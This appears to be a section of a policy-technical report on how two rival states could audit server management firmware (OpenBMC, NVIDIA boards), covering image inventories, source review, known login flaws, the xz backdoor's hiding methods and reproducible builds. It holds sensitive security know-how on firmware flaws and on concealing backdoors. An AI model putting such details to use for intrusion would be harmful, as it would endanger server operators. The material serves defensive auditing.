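NVIDIA has been reducing the differences between its own version of OpenBMC and upstream. Kodihalli, in *NVIDIA's OpenBMC Contributions and the Road Ahead*, describes a shift over the past year from private patches to upstream work, made partly for this purpose. In September 2025 OpenBMC added a GB200 machine to its automatic builds, on a build server that NVIDIA provided. But a vendor can still use code before upstream accepts it. The OpenBMC change history for NVIDIA's GPU sensor code records a test on an image that contained several patches still under review, including the board's device tree, so nobody could have rebuilt that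 image from a single upstream commit.

NVIDIA has also changed how some data moves inside the BMC. OSFC's *Adapting OpenBMC for NVIDIA Platforms*, the summary of a conference talk, mentions shared memory (memory that several programs can read directly) as another channel for power and temperature data that allows faster Redfish reports. An auditor who knew only the usual route through D-Bus might waste time reviewing code that some of the reported readings never pass through.

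### One image, several boards

Until recently NVIDIA built a separate image for each variant of a board, even when the variants shared 90% or more of their hardware. Each image needed its own tests and releases. Singh (2026), in *nvidia-pcm*, describes the program he wrote at NVIDIA to end this. It lets one image recognise the board it is on and choose the right settings:

1. Replaceable parts of a server carry a small memory chip with an identity record, which includes the product name. When the BMC starts, an existing service reads these records and publishes them on D-Bus.
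2. The nvidia-pcm program opens its configuration files one after another. Each file gives the values to look for, such as a particular product name.
3. At the first file that matches, the program copies that file's settings into a plain text file and exits. The settings might give the location of a list of GPUs and their connections. If nothing matches, the program uses default settings.
4. Other services read the text file when they start. They need no code for recognising the board.

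In Singh's example, the file that distinguishes two variants has about 30 lines. He says the new approach replaced the separate images, but he gives no absolute figures because the production system is proprietary. OpenBMC's Entity Manager already offered a more general way to recognise hardware, and Singh presents his program as a lighter tool for a narrower job.

A shared image gives auditors fewer images to review, but its hash no longer fully determines how a server behaves. The identity record on the board selects the settings, so anyone who rewrites the record can select different ones. Singh considers it reasonable to trust these chips in enterprise servers, but says to reconsider this if attackers might have physical access. In an audit between states, the host state always has physical access. The Vera Rubin device tree includes an output called BMC_FRU_WP, which appears to control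 write protection for such a record (FRU means field-replaceable unit). If so, software on the BMC could turn the protection off.

The program also has a faster start-up mode, in which it takes the board's name from the text file it wrote earlier instead of reading the identity records again. Another program with permission to change that file could therefore choose the settings for the next start.

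Singh's paper is also unclear about where new configuration files go. It says that integrators can add a board without rebuilding the image, but elsewhere that the files are part of the read-only image. If the files are in the image, adding one changes the image's hash. If integrators can add files outside the image, an approved hash does not cover them. The auditors should ask NVIDIA which is true of the machines they inspect.

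BlueField's firmware has a similar feature. NVIDIA's *BMC Management* explains that one image contains device trees for two versions of the board, and that a saved bootloader setting can permanently change which tree the BMC uses. The auditors would have to read that setting from each card.

NVIDIA's publications give an auditor useful information about wiring, storage and the choice of settings. They do not identify the commits behind a shipped image, and an auditor cannot use them to rule out private services in it. A device tree only describes the hardware, so someone would have to compare it with an actual board to find an extra chip or a wire that leads somewhere else.

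### Replacing the controller instead

If matching a vendor's firmware to source code is too difficult, the states could try to replace the part that runs it. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared specifications for data-centre equipment, has several that are relevant.

DC-SCM, short for Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module, moves the BMC from the main board to a removable card. The card usually also carries the BMC's flash memory and a root of trust. The specification standardises the card's dimensions, power supply, connector and pin signals. From version 2.0 it also defines a link that combines many slow signals on a few wires. The vendor chooses the BMC chip, root of trust and firmware, and the host board's designer decides what many of the signals control.

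Shannon (2025), an NVIDIA engineer, cited the DC-SCM specification in *Add NVIDIA VR144NVL board*, a patch for an AST2600-based BMC board. In the review of the later Vera Rubin file, Huang confirmed that the flash chip was on a separate BMC module. Neither statement shows that a card from another maker would work in the same tray.

DC-SCM belongs with a wider family of specifications, the Data Center Modular Hardware System (DC-MHS), which divides a server into interchangeable parts. DC-MHS standardises the size and mounting of the main board, the connectors for expansion cards and the form of the power supplies, so a buyer can combine a chassis from one company with a board from another. The vendor still designs the board's circuits and decides the order in which its parts receive power, and a replacement BMC would have to follow that order. NVIDIA has given OCP its designs for the GB200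 rack and trays, which might help an inspector check a board's layout, but the announcement concerns hardware rather than BMC firmware.

An OCP hardware management profile is a machine-readable list of the Redfish functions and data that a server must offer, such as its power state, temperatures and a way to restart it. A test program can query the server and report anything missing. OpenBMC lists compliance with OCP's Redfish requirements among its features. Vendors can write the underlying code however they like and add functions of their own. Firmware that reported false power readings in the right place would still pass the test. OCP has a separate security review scheme for checking the code.

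With these specifications, the two states could commission a card with firmware that both had reviewed and install it in servers from several vendors. They would still need a device tree and board configuration for every type of host board. Most vendors have little reason to supply these, so the agreement would have to require it. The board's existing security chips might also reject an unfamiliar card. Even a successful replacement would leave the HMC, the BlueField BMC and the controllers in the switch trays and power shelves unchanged.

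For a rack like NVIDIA's, replacing the host BMC looks less promising than obtaining the source for all the controllers. For simpler servers with a standard card and a single BMC, replacing the BMC may be the better choice.

### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a software product, usually with the version, supplier and licence of each. Yocto can generate one while it builds an image, so a company that ships OpenBMC-based firmware could supply a detailed SBOM with little extra work. Auditors can use it to find components with known vulnerabilities and to see quickly which source code they still lack.

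The lists that vendors publish can be much coarser. NVIDIA's July 2026 list covers the software for whole DGX systems. It gives the exact version of Grafana, a program that draws charts for administrators, but has only one entry for the GB200's entire BMC image, "DGX BMC 25.06-C". It doesn't list the Linux kernel, the web server or the sensor services inside that image. The HMC appears in the glossary, but the list gives no separate firmware version for it. An earlier NVIDIA list did name the HMC's firmware bundle.

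Licence notices also show part of what the firmware contains. Cisco's *Open Source Used In Blade BMC 5.0.2* lists the open-source software in a Cisco BMC product and explains how customers can request any source code they are entitled to. NVIDIA's *Legal Notices and 3rd Party Licenses* links to similar notices for the BlueField BMC. Companies publish these notices to comply with other people's licences, so they don't need to list their own closed-source programs.

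Even a detailed SBOM is the vendor's own statement about its product. An entry for version 1.36 of a program looks the same whether or not the vendor has altered the code, unless the vendor also lists its changes. If the vendor leaves out a component, by mistake or on purpose, the SBOM doesn't show that anything is missing. The only way to find the missing component is to open the firmware image and account for everything inside.

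### Sorting every file in an image

Suppose an auditor receives a BMC image for a server and a source tree that the vendor says produced it. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method would work for most OpenBMC images.

The auditor first records the hash of the image and the commit of every repository in the source tree. She then divides the image using the board's storage map. With a layout like the Vera Rubin board's, this gives a bootloader, a kernel area and a read-only file system, plus the unassigned 128 KiB and the 4 KiB for the root of trust. The vendor needs to explain any data in either of those two small areas.

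Next she unpacks the file system and the kernel area, which may contain several device trees. She records each file's path, size, permissions and hash in a list of 2,400 entries.

She builds the vendor's source tree and uses Yocto's record of which recipe installed each file to trace the files in the image to their source. She also obtains the upstream code at the commit the vendor based its version on, and compares the two trees recipe by recipe. She then sorts each file into one of four groups.

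| Group | How the auditor recognises it | Example | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Recipe, source and settings match the upstream commit | BusyBox | 2,050 |
| Modified | Upstream has the component, but the vendor changed its source or settings | A sensor service with a patch for power readings | 210 |
| Vendor-only with source | Absent from upstream, and the tree contains everything needed to build it | A board file for nvidia-pcm | 128 |
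| Binary-only | No source in the tree; the recipe copies in a finished program, or no recipe accounts for the file | A closed diagnostic program | 12 |

Some files are hard to classify. A program like nsmd belongs in the vendor-only group only once the auditor has the missing header, because she can't build it without that. If the vendor has used a patch that upstream is still reviewing, the file counts as modified even if upstream accepts the patch a month later. Build options also matter, because the same source can produce a web server with or without a given function. So do the files that tell systemd which programs to start, because a one-line change in one of them can activate a program that upstream includes but leaves inactive.

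At this stage the sorting still depends partly on the vendor's honesty, because a file's name and recipe show where it should have come from, and only a matching build can prove that it did. But the auditor already knows what she has to read. The 2,050 upstream files need one review, which both states can reuse for other servers. For the 210 modified files, she needs to examine the changes closely.

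The number of files in a group is a poor measure of the risk. One of the twelve binary-only files might be a picture for the web page, while another might be a service with full administrator rights that handles every power reading. She therefore checks whether each file starts automatically, which account it runs under, and which D-Bus services and network connections it can reach. She can set aside the harmless ones with a note. For the others, she asks the vendor for the source or for an image without them.

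## Reviewing the source code for flaws and backdoors

Commercial security reviewers look mainly for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Auditors for two rival states would also have to look for deliberate backdoors and for code that misreports power or temperature. Standard tools don't classify such misreporting as a flaw.

### What to read first

A review starts with a list of every point at which someone outside the firmware can send it data. Security engineers call these points the attack surface. The network is the obvious part. In 2026 runZero, the security company HD Moore co-founded, scanned the internet for BMCs and similar devices. *Lights Out*, the slides of Moore's talk on the study, reports that 126,151 hosts answered. About 67% offered Redfish and 32% offered IPMI, and many also had a remote console open.

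The host's operating system is another way into the BMC. On OpenBMC, a program with full rights on the host can send IPMI commands over an internal channel and use them to create a BMC account or change a password without first logging in to the BMC. OpenBMC includes a filter for these commands, but it is off by default. In a monitored data centre, the host state runs the operating system, so unless the filter is switched on, that state could get around any agreement about who holds the BMC's passwords.

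Other components on the board can also send the BMC harmful data. Network cards, power supplies and GPU boards share a management bus with the BMC, and an AI server has many such components. The BMC requests a description from each one. According to Moore, nothing on the bus verifies a component's identity, and some BMC code uses the lengths and counts in the reply without checking them.

Reviewers then read the code for logging in and for updating firmware, because one mistake there can give an attacker full control of the BMC. In the login code, they check that every path to an open session goes through the password test. In the update code, they focus on what the BMC does with a file before verifying its signature. Moore found update code that trusts lengths written in the file before this check, so an unsigned file could do harm without passing it. For AI servers, this first round should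 also cover the code that handles power readings and the configuration files that scale them.

Automated tests come next. A static analyser searches source code for patterns that often cause flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. According to Eclypsium's summary of OpenBMC's vulnerability record, fuzzing the web server exposed a flaw that let a user crash it, and work on that flaw led to a second one in the same code. Fuzzers are much worse at finding logic errors, because an error such as a login succeeding when it should fail doesn't cause a crash.

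The build settings are also worth an hour of review. Compilers and operating systems offer protections that make memory errors harder to exploit, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. NVIDIA's team found five such protections missing from the AMI firmware it studied. An auditor with the build files can look up most of these settings directly.

Dependencies, the components that OpenBMC takes from elsewhere or adds for convenience, come last. Some don't need a review because the auditors can delete them. One example is slpd-lite, a small service that helps other devices discover the BMC on a network. A monitored server at a known address has little use for it. OpenBMC installed slpd-lite by default, and in 2024 it turned out to have a memory error that anyone able to send it a network message could trigger.

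Even a perfect review would leave some weaknesses in place because the IPMI standard requires them. One is the release of password hashes. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) describes a scan in which the security company Lava found this leak on about two thirds of the 36,872 IPMI interfaces it could reach. More than 30% of the leaked values matched passwords from common word lists or predictable factory labels, and the affected machines included servers at companies that rent out GPUs. The standard also requires the BMC to store passwords in a form it can recover. OpenBMC encrypts them, but Moore notes that it keeps the key material beside the encrypted file. Because the code is open source, the auditors can address these weaknesses by building an image without network IPMI.

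### How many hours a full reading takes

Reading the code would take roughly 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half for one person working 1,600 hours a year. This estimate assumes that OpenBMC's own services and one vendor's additions total 500,000 lines, and that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour.

But the image also contains the Linux kernel and many libraries. The whole kernel has roughly 40 million lines, most of them for hardware that no BMC has, so the table assumes that a BMC build compiles a twentieth of the kernel.

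| Code | Assumed lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBMC services and vendor additions | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Parts of the Linux kernel in the build | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Libraries and basic programs | 1,500,000 | 7,500 |
| **Total** | **4,000,000** | **20,000** |

That is twelve and a half years of one person's work, eight times the first estimate. These numbers are all assumptions, and the reading speed matters most. Two hundred lines an hour may be reasonable for finding ordinary mistakes, but someone looking for a carefully hidden function would read more slowly. If each state insists on its own complete reading, the total doubles to 40,000 hours.

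A government could afford this. A team of 25 could finish both readings in a year, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI cluster. It may be harder to find 25 people who know this kind of code well and whom their own government trusts. Keeping up with changes takes less work. If a tenth of the first 500,000 lines changed every year, reading the new lines would take 250 hours, plus the time to understand how they affect the rest.

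The states could avoid some of this work by using other people's reviews. OCP runs a scheme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), in which a device maker hires a review company from an approved list and gives it access to the product. The maker receives the detailed findings, and a short report for publication lists the firmware's version and hash, the review's scope and the remaining flaws.

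The hash is useful because it ties the review to one image, but this also means that a report on one vendor's OpenBMC build doesn't cover another vendor's, or even the same vendor's next release. A rival state would also object that the maker chooses and pays the reviewer, and that the detailed findings stay private. Such a report could help the auditors decide where to look first, but a state that distrusts the vendor would still want its own access to the code, like the access Britain obtained to Huawei's.

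### runZero's 2026 study

Moore's study gives a better idea of what a determined team can find. The team collected 282 firmware versions as shipped by 40 vendors, unpacked them, and ran the programs through a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate source code. Several AI language models then examined the results.

In each pass through the code, the team recorded possible flaws and tried to refute them. It ran the remaining ones in an emulator, tested some on nine physical servers, and used its internet scan to estimate how many machines each flaw affected. It also scanned a sample of corporate networks.

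The result was 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across 31 vendors. Moore rates nine as critical, 14 as high and the other 100 as medium or lower. The team drafted 35 advisories (formal warnings that describe a flaw to a vendor and its customers) covering eight vendors. H3C and Dell each have 12 of the confirmed flaws, Huawei and Supermicro nine each, and HPE eight. Others are in products from companies such as Eaton, which makes power equipment, so the total includes more than BMC flaws.

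Most of the flaws require a valid login, but the team found four sequences of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that an attacker can exploit without one. Moore estimates that an attacker without a password could previously take over 2% of the devices on the public internet, and that the new findings raise this to 23%. On the corporate networks, the share rose from 8% to 29%. Kerner, reporting on a second talk, gives somewhat different percentages that also show a large increase.

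The findings are also relevant to Chinese servers. Moore lists Huawei's openUBMC as affected by a default key for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring equipment. The key gives full administrator rights, and resetting the administrator's password does not remove it. He also says H3C uses OpenBMC, and TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) lists "OpenBMC-derived systems from H3C and Nvidia" among the affected products. This supports a link between H3C's firmware and OpenBMC but doesn't show how much code they share.

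Moore is unusually open about the work that led nowhere. The firmware audits produced 620 leads, and the team wrote up 396 failed experiments. In mid-July it was tracking 313 items, of which 273 were still blocked. He gives five examples of suspected flaws that proved harmless. Three of them had already reached a draft advisory, and two had gone to a vendor, with caveats. A company can apologise for a false alarm, but a mistaken report of a backdoor could do lasting damage between rival governments. A joint audit would therefore need a rule that nobody makes an accusation until both teams have reproduced the flaw.

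### The OpenBMC login flaw

One of the most serious flaws was in OpenBMC's own code. An IPMI login is an exchange of several messages, and each one should set a value that the next one checks. Under some conditions, OpenBMC continued the login without loading the account's real password. It then checked the client's answer against a default key in its source code, so an attacker could log in as any user.

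The code uses a secret before anything has given it a proper value, a type of error programmers will recognise. The hardcoded password in Supermicro's firmware is closely related. The password was not in any public repository, but that did not protect it, because anyone can download the firmware and take it apart.

In 2021, Google's researchers had already reported a flaw in OpenBMC's login code that let an attacker bypass the IPMI login and take full control of the system. Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296*, a database entry on that flaw in OpenBMC 2.9, links to advisories from Google and Intel. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and developers fixed it with five changes that are still in the code. The new flaw was in the same login protocol, so the earlier report and public fix had not led to a review thorough enough to find it.

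Because vendors share the code, the new flaw reached many products. Kerner names Supermicro's newest generation, NVIDIA's BlueField cards, and machines from Intel, Google and other large operators. Even if two states reviewed the host BMC of a GB200 compute tray perfectly, the BlueField card in the same tray could still have this flaw.

Kerner described the vulnerabilities as largely unpatched when Moore presented them in August 2026. In a notice that month, *Lights Out BMC Research*, runZero listed OpenBMC among eight affected firmware families but withheld the technical details until the vendors' time to prepare fixes had run out. On 15 September, todb's runZero post *Lights Out* (2026) disclosed critical login and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code.

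Moore's slides give CVE numbers, the public catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities, for some of the errors. CVE-2026-65219, for example, is a login check calculated from uninitialised key data, but the slides don't tie that number to a product. An auditor would need the exact change that repairs OpenBMC, and would then have to check that each vendor's source tree contains it. A vendor's statement that it has addressed "the runZero findings" would be too vague to rely on.

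### What NVIDIA's team found without source code

NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware is a useful comparison because the team had only a firmware image from a device. The 18 vulnerabilities they found resemble those in open code. The login program compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so the response time revealed how much of a guess was correct. The firmware encrypted its passwords but stored the keys with them, much as OpenBMC does. An undocumented function let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running program. A classic memory error in the login code let an attacker run programs without logging in.

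Keeping the firmware closed therefore did not make it safer, though having the source code would have saved work. Moore's team, for instance, had to rebuild the memory layout of an HPE image before its decompiler produced anything usable. A reviewer with the source can skip such steps and spend the time reviewing the code.

Source code also makes patches easier to check. NVIDIA says its analysis allowed it to verify the patches for its own products, but anyone else verifying a patch to a closed image has to reverse-engineer the new version too. For OpenBMC, a reviewer can read the few lines that changed. With complete source code, the auditors can also list every command the firmware accepts, including undocumented ones like AMI's.

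OpenBMC's openness allowed outsiders to see which shared code caused the login flaw, and it lets any vendor or government write a fix without waiting for someone else. It didn't prevent the flaw, though, and Moore's method would probably have worked even if the code had been closed.

### Old components and late fixes

A firmware image may contain old components with publicly known flaws, even if the auditors find nothing new. Eclypsium compared several OpenBMC implementations in early 2025.

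| Implementation | Linux kernel, with release date | OpenSSL encryption library, with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream OpenBMC | 4.17.18 (August 2018) to 6.1.77 (February 2024), depending on the hardware layer | 3.4.0 (October 2024) |
| Intel S2600WF | 4.9.37 (July 2017) | 1.1.1w (September 2023), out of support |
| Dell R670csp | 5.10.161 (December 2022) | 3.1.5 (January 2024) |
| Supermicro X14DBG-AP | 5.15.0 (October 2021) | 1.1.1g (April 2020), out of support |
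| AMI OneTree 2.0 | 6.6.47 (August 2024) | 3.4.0 (October 2024) |

In the comparison, AMI has the newest kernel, and AMI and upstream both have the newest OpenSSL. AMI took part in the paper, which is a reason for caution about this result. The comparison also counts vulnerabilities by version number and ignores backported fixes, which a vendor copies into an older version without changing its number. A vendor that backports carefully could therefore look much worse than it is.

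Such totals mean little, as the kernel counts show. Eclypsium lists up to 2,920 known vulnerabilities for Supermicro's kernel from 2021, but only up to 1,961 for Intel's older kernel from 2017. Many kernel vulnerabilities are in drivers or features that a given BMC doesn't use. Auditors with the source can check which ones apply, and the table is a reasonable place to start.

IBM's bulletins from 2026 show how fixes reach users of a fork. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* describes a flaw that let anyone on the network disrupt the BMC's web service without logging in. The flaw affected firmware versions FW1110.00 to FW1110.11, and IBM fixed it in FW1110.20. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7254* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 27 May as the publication date.

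A worse flaw followed two months later. According to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868*, a user with a read-only account could gain administrator rights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7868* (2026) dates the flaw to 28 July. It affected versions up to FW1110.20, the release that had fixed the previous flaw, so customers now needed FW1110.30. A third flaw followed on 19 August. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) describes an error in the firmware update process that let an administrator run arbitrary code on the BMC under specific conditions. It affected an older release line, FW1060.00 to FW1060.80.

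The July flaw would have mattered a great deal in a monitored data centre. An inspecting state would naturally ask for a read-only account on each BMC, and the host state might agree because such an account shouldn't be able to change anything. On the affected versions, inspectors could have used that account to gain the power to switch the servers off, and the host state would have had good reason to suspect them of wanting it.

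The owner of a server made by another company can't use IBM's version ranges to determine whether that server has the same errors. Someone has to find the faulty lines and search for them in the other company's source code. Eclypsium describes the same difficulty with shared libraries, where a vendor may have inherited a flaw that no advisory mentions for its product.

Publishing a fix early can also put servers at risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old code. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* described a critical flaw in EDK II, the open code on which many companies base their servers' start-up firmware. Researchers at Anthropic and Google had found the flaw, and the plan was to keep it private until January 2027, but AMI published a description and a fix in September, before most manufacturers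 had updated their products. If two states had to review every update together before installing it, their servers would stay vulnerable for longer, so the agreement would need a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

### Flaws that someone planted

A planted flaw can look exactly like a mistake. An agency that wanted secret access to OpenBMC could get it through an uninitialised key or a missing length check as easily as through an obvious backdoor, and whoever wrote the code could plausibly blame carelessness. Nothing suggests that anyone planted OpenBMC's login flaw, but the code alone cannot show whether it was deliberate.

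The best-documented case of a planted backdoor in open software is xz, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful changes to the project and became one of its maintainers. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that let its owner into some systems through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

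The attacker hid the main program in files that looked like test data for the compression tool. The script that activated it was in the project's downloadable release archives but not in its public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. Many Yocto recipes for third-party libraries download such archives. Auditors therefore have to review the files that the build actually fetches and compare each archive with the repository it supposedly came from.

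Jia Tan also made a much smaller change, adding a stray full stop to a build file. It caused a test for a security feature to fail every time, so the build silently left that feature out. Anyone could make such a typing error, so it looked suspicious only once people knew what else Jia Tan had done.

The case suggests that joint auditors should repair every exploitable flaw, whatever its origin, because an attacker can use an honest mistake just as well as a planted one. They should assess intent separately and look for evidence of it outside the faulty lines. The project's history shows who made a change, who approved it and what else those people worked on. A pattern across several changes is much stronger evidence than a single error. OpenBMC's legal agreement ties contributions to a person or company, which makes an invented identity harder to use, but a government could still use a real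 engineer with a real job.

Freund became suspicious when he saw strange behaviour, not while reviewing the code, and he then had the source to investigate it. The two states could similarly measure how their approved firmware behaves in a laboratory, including its response times and network traffic, and investigate any server that behaves differently.

### Whether open code is safer

The usual argument for open code is that more people can find its mistakes. OpenBMC offers some support for this, since Google's researchers found the 2021 flaw and one set of public fixes could serve every vendor that uses the code. But people don't necessarily read code just because it is open. *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu*, on the Czech site Root.cz, gives the age of the EDK II flaw as sixteen years. The code reserved 504 bytes for part of a network message without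 checking the message's length. *V OpenBSD byla 37 let stará chyba umožňující získání roota*, also on Root.cz, reports a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful code audits. One of the two errors behind it was in code from 1988.

Defenders of open code can answer that closed firmware is no better. Moore found the same missing check on encrypted messages in three separate vendors' codebases, and NVIDIA's results also support this. Nobody can count the old flaws in code that no outsider has read. On this evidence, it would be hard to claim that OpenBMC has either fewer or more flaws than a good commercial product.

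For two rival states, being able to examine the same code matters more than the number of flaws in it. If a suspicious function appears in closed firmware, only the vendor can explain it, and at least one state will doubt the explanation. With open code, engineers from both states can read the same lines and run the same test. They may still disagree about why the function is there, but they can agree to remove it.

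AI is narrowing the gap between open and closed code for anyone looking for flaws. Moore's project used 38 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process, in one month. Only 5% went to unpacking and analysing the firmware, while half went to measurement at scale and 14% to reproducing and emulating flaws. If a joint audit followed this pattern, AI would save many of the 20,000 hours of reading, but people would need much of that time to check the results.

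The models also miss things. Moore gave eight of them the same decompiled module from an HPE controller, with twelve known entries to look for. All eight found six of the entries, but only one model found each of the two hardest. Some answers described a safety check that the code did not contain. Moore recommends using several models and counting how often they agree, which is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. But in a search for a planted flaw, the most important finding may be one that only one model reports. Each state could run its own models on the same commit and exchange complete lists of findings, and human reviewers would then have to examine those that appear only once.

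## Building the firmware independently and comparing the results

Even a perfect source review proves nothing about a delivered image until someone shows that the image was built from that source. *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird* (Lebon, 2026) explains that users can rule out hidden tampering by rebuilding an image themselves and checking that the result is bit-for-bit identical to the published one.

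Comparing independent builds requires a reproducible build process, which produces the same image whoever runs it. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for protected processor areas such as Intel's SGX, also describes a weaker standard, under which two binaries may differ as long as they behave the same. Rival states should insist on identical binaries wherever they can, because anyone can compare two hashes in a second, while proving that two different binaries always behave the same can take as much work as reviewing them.

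### Why two honest builds differ

Most programmers never notice that their builds differ, because the resulting programs work equally well. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the research, describes a study that traced the builds of 180 randomly chosen packages from Debian, a Linux distribution. The main causes of differences were timestamps, randomness, file order, language settings, and user or host names.

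Some causes are harder to spot. *Nix* (2026) gives the example of two tasks that run at the same time. A different processor may finish them in the opposite order, which changes the output if the build records that order. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found builds that copy the build machine's settings into their output, including the number of processor cores.

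| Cause | How it changes the image | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Programs record their build date | Give every tool the same fixed date |
| Paths | The compiler writes the location of source files into the program | Replace real paths with a standard one |
| File order | Two disks list the same folder in different orders | Sort the list before using it |
| Archive details | Archives store each file's owner and date | Set both to fixed values |
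| Host details | Build scripts copy machine names or settings into a file | Clear or fix these values first |
| Parallel tasks | The order of completion varies | Write the results in a set order |
| Compiler versions | Two versions translate the same line differently | Fix the version and build the compiler from source too |
| Signatures | Only the holder of the private key can create them | Compare the rest and check the signature separately |

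The Linux kernel's build process can also sign the kernel's drivers with a new key each time and then discard the key, so no two kernels built this way are identical. To get matching results, builders have to switch this off or supply a fixed key.

The firmware company 3mdeb (2019) worked through some of these causes with coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's start-up firmware. Older versions of coreboot saved the build machine's host name in the image. 3mdeb's engineers built in containers, isolated software environments that each received a random host name, so every image was different. They traced another difference to a single line in iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network. After they overrode the value in that line, repeated builds matched, but 3mdeb still didn't consider the images reproducible. Repeated builds in one laboratory can match because they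 share something that another laboratory lacks.

### Yocto's tests and the missing OpenBMC test

OpenBMC inherits much of this work from Yocto. According to the Yocto Project's *Reproducible Builds*, the same configuration should produce the same binary now or in five years, in any folder and on any supported Linux system. Yocto limits which of the host's programs a build can use and gives each recipe access only to the components it depends on.

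An automated test builds the software twice, in different folders. The first build may reuse stored results, while the second normally starts from scratch. The test then compares the packages, the bundles of files from which Yocto assembles an image. In release 3.3, everything in Yocto's core layer passed except the Go language and some Ruby documentation. In *Two questions about build-path reproducibility in Debian*, Purdie (2024) put the core layer at about 1,000 pieces of software and reported that all of it was reproducible in daily tests. In *Reproducible OS images*, Purdie (2025) again reported that 100% of the core packages were reproducible.

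A log from the Yocto Project (2025) records a failed reproducibility test on 9 December 2025, in which the Rust compiler package differed between two builds. A BMC image would not normally contain that compiler, but auditors should check the results for the exact version of Yocto they use.

None of this establishes that an OpenBMC image is reproducible. Yocto guarantees reproducibility only for its build tool and core layer, and according to its documentation, adding any other layer voids the guarantee. OpenBMC adds several layers, which contain the web server, the sensor services and the vendors' own programs. The copy of the Yocto Project guide in OpenBMC's source tree also mentions a bug that makes some programs depend on the build folder if developers use a particular optimisation.

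A search found no published test that builds a complete OpenBMC image twice and compares the results. Vendors may have run such tests privately. The nearest public equivalent is Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot*, which builds each coreboot image twice and compares the pair. It leaves out payloads, the programs that coreboot starts, and uses the same compiler both times.

Package tests also miss the last stage, when the build packs the files into a compressed file system and joins it to the kernel and bootloader. *The state of reproducible Builds* (Watt, 2019) described an early Yocto test that built a small image twice but compared only its packages. A test of OpenBMC should cover the finished image. It would cost little, and two governments could run it long before reaching any agreement, for the boards that interest them.

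The two states would also need to repeat the build years later, for instance to investigate an old image. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tested this kind of later rebuild on apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Of 15,831 app versions that had been reproducible in the past, about 94% still matched when rebuilt. The sample excluded apps that had never been reproducible, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would match at the first attempt. The states could improve their chances of a match by storing the compilers and downloaded source archives with the approved image.

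### Two states build the same source

Suppose the host state and the inspecting state want to build the firmware for one server. The details are invented, but the method uses ordinary tools.

1. The teams agree on a commit for every repository, a hash for every archive that the build downloads, and one file of build settings. Each team downloads everything separately, checks the hashes and disconnects its machine from the network.
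2. Both teams build the image. One hash begins with 7c1e and the other with b940. Changing a single bit changes the whole hash, so the teams don't yet know whether the difference is large or small.
3. They divide both images using the board's storage map. The bootloaders match, and so do the kernels. The file systems differ in thousands of places, but they are compressed, so one small change can shift much of the data after it.
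4. They unpack the file systems and compare the hashes of all 2,400 files. Only one file differs, a vendor's diagnostic program.
5. They examine it with diffoscope, an open-source tool that displays the differences between files in readable form. Two characters differ in a text that the program prints with its version number. One copy has "16" and the other has "64".

The host state's machine has 16 processor cores and the inspecting state's has 64, so the teams suspect that a build script copied the core count into the program. The inspecting state's team limits its machine to 16 cores and builds again, and this time the hashes match.

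The teams should remove the difference even though its cause is innocent, because a hidden function elsewhere in the firmware could read that text and start only when it finds "64". They could search the source for such a function, but it is easier to delete the line that copies the number and build again. Both machines will then produce the same image, however many cores they have.

It would be more worrying if the two copies differed in the instructions that scale power readings and still differed after the teams had matched every setting. Someone might have tampered with one of the build machines, so each team could repeat the build on a new computer while the other team watched. An unexplained difference should block approval, even if nobody can show that it is harmful.

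The two states can also ignore harmless differences. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) recommends sorting the parts of a program whose order has no effect before comparing two copies. This saves work when the developers won't repair their build. But both states must trust the sorting program and agree that the order has no effect, so they should use this method only as a stopgap.

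Finding the cause of a difference often takes manual work. In the study of functional package management, automatic checks for common causes such as embedded dates explained the differences in only 19.7% of the packages that had a detailed comparison. A first joint build of a complete AI server image could therefore require weeks of tracing. Later builds should go faster because most repairs carry over.

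It is better for the teams to share instructions for setting up the build machine, and for each state to obtain the tools itself, than to share one ready-made build container. With a shared container, their images would probably match at once, but a compromised tool in it would affect both images.

Once the two states' images match, both teams still have to compare them with the image the vendor delivered. If the vendor's image differs, the cause could be a missing patch, a different build setting or a deliberate addition. The vendor should supply whatever explains the difference, and both teams should then rebuild with it.

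### Comparing a signed image

The vendor's image will normally carry a signature that neither state can recreate. Linux distributions have the same problem with packages. According to openSUSE's *Reproducible Builds*, a package from the openSUSE build service matches a user's own build only after the user removes the signature with a standard command.

Suppose a simple firmware image ends with a 512-byte signature, the length produced by a 4,096-bit RSA key, which is a common type. The auditors could hash everything before the signature in the vendor's image and compare the result with a hash of their own unsigned build. They could then use the vendor's public key to check that the signature is valid for that content. Finally, they could append the signature to their own build and compare the two complete files.

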